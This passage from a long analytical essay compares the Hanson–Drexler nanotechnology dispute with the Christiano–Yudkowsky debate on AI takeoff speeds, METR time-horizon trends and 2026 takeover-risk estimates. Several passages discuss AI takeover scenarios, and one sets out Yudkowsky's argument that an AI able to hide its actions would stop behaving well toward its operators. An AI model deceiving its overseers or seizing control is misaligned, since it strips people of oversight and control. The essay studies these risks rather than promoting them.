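The example assumes that better tools shorten every part of a step, which Hanson had disputed long before. In 1996 Dan Clemmensen, a fellow member of the mailing list, predicted that nanotechnology would melt down the existing economy before a new one could emerge. Hanson asked why the change would be that fast, and Clemmensen pointed to feedback, since nanotechnology would produce better nanotechnology. Hanson replied that feedback implies "only change at some speed". He argued that people must still imagine, design, test, tune and market each machine, and he expected the design to be hard.

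If fabrication takes 80 percent of a development cycle, making it instantaneous would make the cycle five times as fast. If it takes 20 percent, the cycle would be only 1.25 times as fast. Drexler's claim that stiff parts are easier to design matters here because it is the part of his argument that would shorten design time too. The claim is plausible for a single gear or bearing, but less so for a whole factory, where changing one part can cause problems in several others.

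Hanson also pointed out that novels and music already spread as fast as files, yet have not improved rapidly as a result. He was answering Drexler's suggestion that new products could spread that fast too, since their designs would be files. Rapid distribution would help a country equip an army with a design it already had, but would not help it develop a better one.

Peter McCluskey (2013), in a review of *Radical Abundance*, agreed that Drexler had not argued convincingly for acceleration. He suggested that investment would probably surge once venture capitalists realised that a few years' work would produce commercial products, a reason for acceleration that Drexler had left out. This seems a more likely cause than fast file-sharing, and it requires no new physics. But it would not help a single leader much, because investors would also fund competitors.

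### Five assumptions and the general-purpose computer

Hanson wrote *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* for a December 2003 conference, whose organisers invited him after he complained about an earlier government report on the social effects of nanotechnology. The paper separates the radical vision of nanotechnology into five assumptions, each added to the ones before. Hanson considers the milder combinations more likely, but the radical ones more important if they happen.

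In the mildest scenario, manufacturers achieve only atomic precision, meaning they can put some atoms where they want them. This might bring cheaper computers, better sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants. Each product would have its own effects, and economists could treat the development as a continuation of ordinary growth.

General plants would come next, making many different products and displacing most specialised factories. Hanson compares them to general-purpose computers, which displaced most special-purpose signal processors. Specialised circuits are faster and use fewer transistors and less energy, but mass production made computers cheap, and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. General plants would need similar advantages. In *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), a mailing-list post written while preparing for the conference, Hanson called the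 efficiency penalty for generality "a big question" and noted that most manufacturing equipment is highly specialised.

Computers also show that specialised hardware pays for itself when a single task is large enough, as it did when bitcoin miners replaced ordinary processors with chips that only mine bitcoin. Making a million identical drones is a task of that kind, so a state that wanted them might find general-purpose plants less valuable than Drexler supposed, at least once it had settled on a design.

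The third assumption is local production, in which small general plants in or near homes do most manufacturing. Such plants would have to run almost without people, diagnosing and repairing their own faults. Clemmensen (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, thought this too strict, since people already make sophisticated products at home from simple mass-produced parts when they cook. Hanson expected any company that owned the standards for home plants to hold a commanding position in the economy, as Intel and Microsoft did in personal computing. Power could therefore concentrate without a sudden jump in technology.

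The fourth assumption, over-capacity, is that local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do. Using a plant would then cost very little. Makers would pay mainly for design, marketing and regulation, plus the energy and materials in each copy.

Friedman described the same kind of economy in a 2010 talk, which a blogger transcribed as *The Economic Models For Nanotechnology* (2011). The first copy of a product would be expensive and the rest cheap, as with software. He expected several firms to sell competing versions of each product, and buyers to switch quickly when a better one appeared, as spreadsheet users did when Lotus overtook VisiCalc. He also imagined machines that could take a product apart and record its structure. A company might spend $100 million designing a car and sell it for $20,000, while competitors sold copies for $500. If weapons were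 as easy to copy, a leader would lose part of its advantage whenever a rival captured one.

None of these four assumptions implies a jump. Computers took about forty years to become general, local and mostly idle, from the government machines of the 1940s to the home computers of the 1980s. The United States led for most of that time and gained a large industry but not the power to dominate everyone else.

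The computer stops being a useful precedent at the fifth assumption, self-reproduction, because a computer cannot build another computer. Hanson assumes a plant that can copy itself in much less than a year. He writes that this could give "a large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage" to the first company or military to achieve it. His 2013 critique left this argument out.

Supporters of assemblers had long argued that self-copying would make products cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the example of potatoes, which contain intricate molecular machinery but cost less than a dollar a pound, because a potato can make more potatoes with only soil, water, air and sunlight. The potato also shows that self-copying does not guarantee sudden growth or a decisive advantage for whoever controls it, since each generation takes a season and needs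 a field.

Clemmensen objected that self-reproduction is not a separate assumption, because it follows from atomic precision and general plants. A plant that can make nearly anything can presumably make another plant. But Hanson's loose use of "general" includes a plant that makes most kinds of furniture and nothing else, which could not copy itself. Even a plant that could make all its own parts might need months and a skilled crew to make them. The fifth assumption adds the speed that a sudden advantage depends on.

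### How large and how sudden

Hanson names four quantities that would set the effect of self-reproduction:

- the cost of production just before it arrives, which determines how large the advantage is
- the time a plant takes to copy itself
- the lead that the first successful group has in development
- the supply of product designs that can exploit the lower costs

The last three determine how sudden the advantage is. Hanson's abstract, posted before the conference, listed only prior costs and copying time. The two he added bring his list close to Drexler's 1986 argument, which relied on a leading force and a stock of designs prepared in advance.

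Prior cost may be the most important of the four and the easiest to overlook. In his first thoughts on the subject, Hanson suggested that a self-copying plant might cost far more to design than an ordinary general plant. In that case, ordinary plants might already be plentiful when the first self-copying one appeared, and the transition would have little effect. If ordinary plants made goods for two dollars a kilogram and self-copying ones made them for one, the owner of a self-copying plant would have a good business but would not dominate the economy. If the previous cost were a thousand dollars a kilogram, the owner could produce a thousand times as much for the same money.

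Copying time determines how long a rival's existing plants would protect it. Suppose the rival has a million ordinary plants, and the leader has one self-copying plant with the output of one ordinary plant. The leader needs twenty doublings to match the rival's output. That takes ten years if each copy takes six months, twenty weeks if each takes a week, and less than six hours at Drexler's 1,000 seconds per copy.

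Drexler still defended the last figure in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). He imagined molecular parts one nanometre apart moving past a device at ten centimetres a second, which would allow 100 million reactions a second. He divided this rate by 100 to allow for the rest of the factory, and concluded that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. Nick Szabo (1994) had already questioned this way of estimating copying time, citing Tim May's observation that the "operations" being counted were only vaguely specified.

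Drexler's estimate also assumes enough energy and cooling. If each factory weighed 100 kilograms and each atom took one electronvolt to place, building one copy would take about 0.8 megawatts. The twentieth doubling would then need more than 400 gigawatts, nearly the average electricity consumption of the United States. The leader would run out of power long before reaching a million factories in six hours, unless the early copies spent much of their time building power stations. Growth over several months is easier to believe, and might still be fast enough to alarm a rival.

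### What the concession leaves standing

Hanson's concession leaves the sudden scenario possible but makes it much more demanding. Self-copying plants would have to arrive before ordinary general plants had made goods cheap. The first ones would also have to copy themselves quickly and belong to a group that was well ahead of its rivals and had useful designs ready.

If development goes as Drexler describes, that combination is less likely. He repeated to Open Philanthropy that soft machines would lead to hard ones by continuous advances, and he expected the early machines to matter less at first than ordinary synthetic biology. On such a path, the first machines to copy themselves would probably be slow and limited to a few materials. Copying times might then fall over many generations, with rivals watching each one. By 2013 Drexler no longer described a single breakthrough. He and Pamlin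 expected technology to surprise military planners "not once, but many times, in many areas".

They also pointed out that the necessary laboratories are small and common, unlike the plants that make nuclear material, and that the critical tools are software, which is easy to pass on. This makes it harder both to keep the method from others and to see a rival's progress. If outsiders can't observe gradual progress, it may shock them as much as a sudden breakthrough would.

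Gradual progress depends on people selling what the early machines make. If those machines are unprofitable, as the small budgets so far might suggest, there will be few ordinary general-purpose factories to reduce the economic shock when self-copying ones arrive. A secret government project that funded every stage of development could then have an enormous cost advantage over a world that still manufactured in the old way. Poor funding makes an assembler less likely in any given decade, but it makes a sudden jump more likely if somebody eventually builds one.

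Hanson's estimate of centuries also assumes that people will do most of the designing. A commenter on *My Critique Of Drexler* thought the estimate accurate on that assumption, but found it perfectly reasonable to expect an acceleration if machine intelligence did much of the work. In 1996, Hanson had doubted that feedback would be fast, mainly because, he argued, design takes time and intelligence. Capable AI would weaken that argument considerably, though it would do less to shorten the tests.

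## Would AI arrive suddenly? The case for continuous takeoff

The best-known argument that AI will arrive gradually is *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. Christiano accepted that AI would eventually make the world economy grow explosively, but he thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world by then. Believers in a fast takeoff instead pictured a world much like that of 2018 in which one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

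Paul Christiano argued that somebody will usually build a worse version of a machine before a good one, because the worse version is easier to build. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly capable one would also have almost as large an effect. Suppose somebody can raise a sum of money, X, to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising X/2 to train one that could merely transform the economy, because its owner would earn enormous profits for six months. With many groups looking for such opportunities, nobody should be able to go straight from ordinary software to world domination.

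Christiano thought human evolution was the best argument against his view. Human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. If the last AI before the decisive one resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and the takeoff would be fast. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers will try to make every AI as useful as they can. An ability that many people are working on usually improves gradually, although one that nobody is trying to improve can jump when something else changes.

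Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the later dispute, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### A test in world output

Christiano defined a slow takeoff by a prediction. World output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If output grows at a constant yearly rate g, it doubles in n years when

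(1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1.

A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. At 3 percent, roughly the recent rate, output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expected AI to produce annual growth of perhaps 50 percent years before it produced 100 percent.

The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise the prediction would be almost trivial, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it doubles. Even with this condition, takeoff could be fast by ordinary standards. If growth climbed steadily from 3 percent a year to 100 percent and then stayed there, the climb would have to last only about 21 months to meet the condition. An economy would also meet it if output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, with each later doubling taking half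 as long as the one before. Mathematically, that economy's output would become infinite eight years after the first doubling began.

### How often technologies jump

Christiano's claim that worse versions come first is partly a claim about history, and the research project AI Impacts spent several years checking it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019) dates the work to at least 2015–2019 and credits a number of contributors. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate:

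size in years = (new record − level expected from the old trend) ÷ old yearly improvement.

One trend was the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. In a table that AI Impacts (2015) later updated, the steamship Oregon crossed at 18.6 knots in 1884, and a converted First World War bomber made the first non-stop flight in 1919 at 106 knots. The table lists the flight as a jump of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies that speeds had been rising by roughly a quarter of a knot a year.

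The result depends on the curve researchers draw through the earlier records. Suppose a machine's speed rose from 10 to 20 over fifty years and then jumped to 80. The jump equals 300 years of progress on the old trend if that trend was a straight line, adding 0.2 a year, but only 100 years if the speed was doubling every fifty years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. Large jumps are therefore unusual but far from unknown. The researchers were looking for jumps, and Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Their collection therefore probably contains more jumps than technology in general does, and the figures do not give the odds of a jump in a technology picked at random.

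The transatlantic telegraph shows that progress can jump even on a measure people care a great deal about. Merchants and governments badly wanted faster news, but a cable that reaches 95 percent of the way across an ocean carries no messages. AI Impacts counted the second cable, in 1866, as a jump of 1,335 years. Yet even this jump followed a worse version, the cable of 1858, which was very slow and failed within weeks.

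### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing since long before *Takeoff speeds* that AI might improve itself abruptly. He went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. He did not dispute that every powerful machine has a slightly worse predecessor, but he argued that the predecessor's effect could be much smaller. As examples, he wrote that no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier, and that chimpanzees do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

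His clearest example was the nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more. If k is the average number of neutrons that each one produces in the next generation, a single neutron leads after n generations to

k^n neutrons.

If each neutron in a reactor produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation (k = 0.999), one starting neutron leaves an average of less than one ten-thousandth of a neutron after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, it leaves about 22,000. A tiny change in the design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold, after which its improvements would lead to ever more improvements instead of tapering off. He pointed out that an almost critical reactor did exist before the first critical one, but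 only about an hour before.

The reactor example supports Yudkowsky's point about usefulness better than his point about surprise. A reactor just below criticality produces no useful power, but measurements can show that it is close. If an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, the reactor multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this rise in 1942 as it built the first reactor, and used it to predict when the reactor would become critical. People who know what to measure can predict some thresholds, but in 2021 nobody had an agreed equivalent of k for AI.

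Yudkowsky also described a threshold that depends on the people around the AI. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. A rise of perhaps a few percent in its ability, enough to let it hide everything, would remove that reason and completely change its behaviour. Christiano's argument about profits is weak here, since nobody makes money from an AI's ability to deceive its owner, and an AI slightly worse at deception would look like a well-behaved product.

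Yudkowsky also rejected the output test. He argued that vaccine designers already worked faster than regulators could approve their vaccines, and that laws against building houses would also stop AI from building them. He therefore expected world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI could act without permission, at which point everybody would die. He asked what kind of AI could double the world economy in four years without leading to something far more powerful within that time.

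Christiano later suggested a way to compare the two views sooner, using the annual revenue of general AI systems. On his own slow view, revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth becomes explosive. He guessed that people who hold the fast view would spread their expectations for that figure evenly, in factors of ten, from $10 million to $10 trillion. Reaching $1 billion would rule out two of those six factors of ten and multiply the odds of the slow view over the fast one by 1.5. Reaching $100 billion would rule out four and triple the original odds. A critic replied that the fast view implies nothing about the revenue of weaker systems, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. The objection is fair if the fast view claims only that the last step will be abrupt, but growing revenue is evidence against the further claim that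 weak AI will have little effect.

### Flight and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky understated what the Wright brothers achieved before their powered aeroplane when he wrote that they had built prototypes, but none that flew 80 percent slower. In 1902 their glider covered more than 600 feet, about five times as far as their first powered flight in 1903, which lasted twelve seconds. By 1905 they could stay up for over half an hour. Powered flight did cross a threshold, but the first powered aeroplane was nearly useless, and aircraft needed more than a decade of steady improvement to become important weapons.

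The Atlantic crossing of 1919 complicates the case for continuous takeoff. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther for sixteen years, yet the speed of crossing the ocean jumped by 351 years' worth of progress because no earlier aeroplane could get across without stopping. Progress would have looked gradual to an engineer measuring aircraft performance but sudden to a merchant measuring how fast he could cross the Atlantic. The example supports Christiano's view that machines improve gradually, but also Yudkowsky's view that a particular use for them can appear suddenly.

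Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. Grace (2015) estimated that the first ones represented about 6,000 years of progress in one step. Physics explains much of this, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium to work at all. But in a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that physics doesn't fully explain the suddenness, because the right kinds of uranium and plutonium were scarce and increasing their production was a large part of the achievement. Another participant disagreed and warned against forcing the history of technology into patterns.

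The atomic bomb was a less dramatic advance in cost than in explosive power. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by 1945 and exploded three devices that year, with a combined force of nearly 60,000 tons of TNT. Dividing the whole cost among those three gives more than $30,000 per ton of explosive force, far more than TNT itself cost. The leap was in how much explosive power one aircraft could carry, and the bomb became cheap only as production grew.

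The bomb is still a much better example for Yudkowsky than the aeroplane. A government paid for years of work that had no customers, and a bomb project that was three-quarters finished had produced nothing an army could use. Christiano's argument would hold for AI if developers could sell what they made at every stage, as they have so far, but not if the decisive capability, like the bomb, had no use until it was finished.

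### The record since 2019

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, neither had a good yardstick for general ability in AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since produced one for software. It hires skilled people to do a set of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

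chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. H is the model's time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures the difficulty of a task and not how long a model can work alone. The people in the comparison are also like new contractors, who lack the background knowledge of a regular employee.

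Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then picked up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

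| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months, which is close to the reported pace given that the tasks had changed. *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

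Forecasters who knew the trend well still guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve.

By AI Impacts' method, this was a small jump. Going from five hours to twelve takes 1.26 doublings, or nearly nine months of progress at the old seven-month rate. Since two and a half months had passed, the new model was about six months ahead of the trend. A ten-year jump would have meant going straight from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 360 working years. The estimate is very uncertain because METR had few long tasks. Its range for the new model ran from 5.3 hours, almost no improvement,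 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold improvement, but even 66 hours is far short of a ten-year jump.

Years of past progress are a poor measure of jumps in a technology that moves this fast, though. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a sudden jump equal to one year of progress would take the best model from 27-hour tasks to tasks of nearly seven working weeks. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a discontinuity, since its smallest category starts at ten years, but a competitor or a government would notice it.

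### A steeper slope is not a jump

When the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, the trend line gets steeper but has no gap. The models arrive sooner or improve a little more each time, so the takeoff is still continuous.

Outsiders who see few models can easily mistake faster progress for a sudden jump. After a year of doubling every 3.6 months, a model would be about three times better than the trend of doubling every seven months predicted, or eleven months ahead of it. Observers who saw every model along the way would see the trend steepen, but those who saw only the first and last might reasonably conclude that AI had jumped by eleven months. Whether progress looks continuous therefore depends partly on how much developers publish.

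With few models to compare, it is hard to tell a faster trend from a jump followed by a milder acceleration, as a dispute about Anthropic's models shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the company's results and suspected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well.

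The way AI progress is measured may also create or hide jumps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people between two and thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement in a model can therefore raise its time horizon from three minutes to thirty, while the next tenfold rise, to five hours, requires much more improvement. A jump in this early range on METR's chart is thus weak evidence of a jump in ability. Later rises are better evidence, because difficulty there increases fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time people take.

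*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. Accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people could raise or lower every horizon by more than a factor of two. Such an error would shift the whole trend line up or down without adding a sudden jump.

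The larger doubt is whether the chart describes AI in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months at the latest pace, and Naam found that the gap was growing. If he is right, AI is less useful and is improving more slowly than the chart suggests, which would be a reason to expect a later takeoff but not a more sudden one.

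Overall, the record since 2019 favours Christiano's description of how AI improves. Weaker systems came first, people paid for them, and no public model was decades ahead of its predecessor. This record does not refute Yudkowsky, who placed the abrupt change at a threshold that AI had not yet reached and would expect smooth progress before then.

### Continuous, fast and dangerous

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI advances without a discontinuity. AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

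Christiano now thinks the slope may be about that steep. In September 2026, when he announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety effort, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. That November, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, took the event's main message to be that the time left to make AI safe was shrinking rapidly.

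In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and a risk of takeover over the same year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He expected developers to lose control at some point of the systems they were producing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wanted AI companies to stop working on better algorithms at once. He thought they should first secure their models and research secrets, since otherwise, if a company slowed down later, someone who had stolen its technology could carry on.

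These warnings are compatible with continuous takeoff. Gradual progress gives people earlier systems to study and some warning, but this helps only if they can learn from each system before the next one arrives. A safety method that takes two years to develop is of little use for a model that is one year away. Some of Yudkowsky's thresholds also apply if progress is continuous, because an AI that improves steadily may still become able to deceive its operators between one test and the next.

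The new estimates are in tension with Christiano's 2018 output test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled over the following year, no four-year doubling could have come first, because the world economy was still growing at only a few percent a year. His prediction would fail even though AI itself had improved continuously. It could still come true if superintelligence needed several years to build factories and get past regulators. A failure would show that Yudkowsky was right to distinguish smooth progress in AI from smooth growth in output, but not that Christiano had been unreasonable, since he had always given a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance.

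### The same argument about nanotechnology

Christiano's case closely resembles Hanson's objection to a sudden assembler breakthrough, that many intermediate capabilities lie between present techniques and a full nanofactory. It also resembles Drexler's later sequence of incremental improvements. But Christiano did not cite the nanotechnology dispute in *Takeoff speeds*, and Yudkowsky did not bring it up in his reply. They argued from brains, reactors, aeroplanes and companies. Hanson took part in both debates, and Astral Codex Ten writes that the "gradualist torch" has passed to Christiano and that his essay revisits some of Hanson's old arguments. The reasoning seems to have reached Christiano through Hanson's long disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI rather than through Hanson's criticism of Drexler.

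In Yudkowsky's argument, nanotechnology is something an AI would build. He expected world output to stay on its trend until an AI made a "nanosystem" and no longer needed human factories or permission. The sudden change in the physical world would then be an assembler breakthrough with an AI as the leading force. The chemical and physical objections to assemblers also apply to this scenario, though an AI might have other ways to take control.

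The argument for gradual progress is stronger for AI than it was for assemblers. It depends on many people building inferior early versions because those versions make money, and that has happened with AI on an enormous scale. Hardly anyone has paid for early mechanosynthesis. AI researchers also have years of measurements of progress, while Hanson had to guess how far nanotechnology had come.

In another respect, AI gives more reason to expect a jump than assemblers do. Grace noted in 2015 that nobody has to build a factory to deploy a new algorithm, and that a single insight can sometimes transform software. A better design for a molecular gear would have to wait for a machine that could make it, but a better algorithm can run the same day on existing computers. A company that found an algorithm worth several years of ordinary progress could therefore use it before its rivals knew about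 it.

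## Could one project grow without the rest of the economy?

A better algorithm still needs chips and electricity, and AI companies buy both. An assembler project would also start out buying its microscopes, computers and purified chemicals from other firms. Premise 4 of the military argument is that the leader can outgrow this dependence and gain productive power much faster than the economy around it. Robin Hanson has disputed this since 1996. His 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky connects the arguments about nanotechnology and AI most directly, because both men treated the two technologies as cases of the same problem.

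### A factory on every acre

Hanson first applied his objection to households, in the mailing-list argument of September 1996. Dan Clemmensen expected people with nanotechnology to drop out of the economy and make what they needed at home. Hanson replied that production, including the labour to run it, made up only about 15 percent of American GDP, as far as he could recall, so making it cheap would leave most other costs in place. He also thought such an easy life at home would require intelligent machines, which early nanotechnology would not supply.

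Six days later Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, set out what the idea assumed. The imagined device would break down its surroundings into feedstock, scan any object up to the size of a house, work out how to build a copy, retool itself for the job and repair itself. If it could also copy itself in less than a year from the contents of an acre of land, Hanson agreed that, under the right property laws, almost everyone with an acre might have one within a hundred copying times. But people would live off their acres only if several other conditions held. Free designs would have to be nearly as good as private ones, and a general-purpose machine at home nearly as efficient as a specialised one far away. Taxes and the cost of defence would have to stay low. The population could not outgrow the supply of acres, and people would have to prefer an isolated plot to a city. Hanson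 had little doubt that such a device would eventually be possible, but asked how likely it was that all these conditions would hold.

A government building an army could ignore much of the list. It already has land, it can disregard copyright, and people's preference for city life wouldn't stop it. The conditions about design and efficiency still apply, because an army needs better weapons than its enemy. Hanson suspected that freely available designs for defence would be nowhere near good enough.

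### Dreams of autarky

Three years later, Hanson generalised the objection in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001). Autarky is economic self-sufficiency, and he argued that futurists keep imagining machines and communities that need far less from the rest of the world than anything in a modern economy does. Cells make most of what they need, and for most of history small tribes did too, so people find self-sufficiency easy to imagine. But modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, in which specialists work near other specialists and trade for everything else.

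Hanson's simplest example is space colonies. European farmers could settle in the Americas because farming communities were largely self-sufficient and their methods worked in the new climate. Even so, few went until moving across the ocean cost about as much as moving within Europe. A space colony could import very little, so it would have to make nearly everything itself. Hanson observed that a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, and that hardly anyone wants one.

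Hanson applied the same reasoning to what he called genie nanotech, a refrigerator-sized factory that makes any product from a design file and a few standard chemicals. By his figures, manufacturing took about 15 percent of GDP, and physical capital for manufacturing about 5 percent. Control over atoms would directly reduce only the cost of that capital. If that capital became free and nothing else changed, the economy would save about 5 percent of its output, or roughly two years of ordinary growth. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a single machine would have to plan production, check quality, deal with waste and recover from errors without human help. Hanson concluded that this needed AI far beyond anything available at the time. So a self-sufficient nanofactory depends on an advance in AI as well as one in chemistry, and Drexler's replication calculation leaves out the advance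 in AI.

*Dreams of Autarky* also contains a forecast about AI that has held up poorly. Hanson expected programs to remain specialised and dependent on their context. He thought they would collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. He thought the most likely way to build one was to copy a human brain onto a computer. Large language models are single programs with broad common sense, and their developers built them without copying a brain.

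The companies that build these models, however, depend heavily on the division of labour, which fits Hanson's view. They train on text that millions of strangers wrote, using chips from a few highly specialised factories. Hanson had treated the generality of a machine and the independence of its maker as parts of one dream, but AI companies have so far built general models without becoming independent of the rest of the economy.

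The essay's examples also include the local singularity, in which one small group improves so quickly that it takes over everything. Hanson wrote that this would require progress in some area to depend only on advances in that area, and those advances to be enough to dominate the world. He knew of no technology that met both conditions.

He conceded that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, but thought the question was whether people would choose it. This is a good argument about consumers, who can buy cheaper goods from abroad, but it is weaker for governments that expect a war. In the Second World War, Germany made much of its fuel from coal, at a cost well above the price of imported oil, because it could not count on imports. It still ran short of fuel, which shows the drawback of isolation. A state might accept a large loss of efficiency to be independent of its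 rivals, but it could hardly accept one so large that they outgrew it.

### Tools that improve tools

Hanson returned to the subject in November 2008 on his blog, where he and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself and take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson accepted that tools can improve each other in a cycle, as when one helps to make a second, the second a third, and the third a better version of the first. Such cycles contribute to ordinary growth, but a burst of mutual improvement usually runs out soon. He counted no more than three bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

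Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that would secretly push a set of tools through such a burst. It would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have made much difference. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and that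 these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's case is good evidence that foresight and a clever plan are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart's tools improved each other too little to set off runaway growth. The two could agree about why Engelbart failed and still disagree about a system that did the inventing itself.

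### A factory that makes its own inputs

In "Total Nano Domination", a later chapter of the debate, Yudkowsky asked whether nanotechnology would spread as computing had. Computers helped engineers design better computers for decades, yet no company or country turned an early lead into control of the world. One reason is that nobody in computing makes everything they need. Engelbart had to buy chips from a firm like Intel and power from the electric company. Better software in his own laboratory did not improve the chips or the power supply, so his gains could compound only through the work he did himself.

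Yudkowsky borrowed the reactor's k, the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, to describe this. A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how it works. Suppose that one unit of improvement makes a further 1.25 units possible if a project can apply it to everything it uses. If the project makes only 60 percent of its inputs, and the suppliers of the rest stay as they were, the effective figure is

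k = 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75.

Each round of improvement is then three-quarters the size of the one before. The rounds add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 units, and growth dies out. The same project would grow very differently if it controlled more of its inputs.

| Share of inputs made locally | Effective k | Size of improvement after 20 rounds, if the first is 1 |
|---|---|---|
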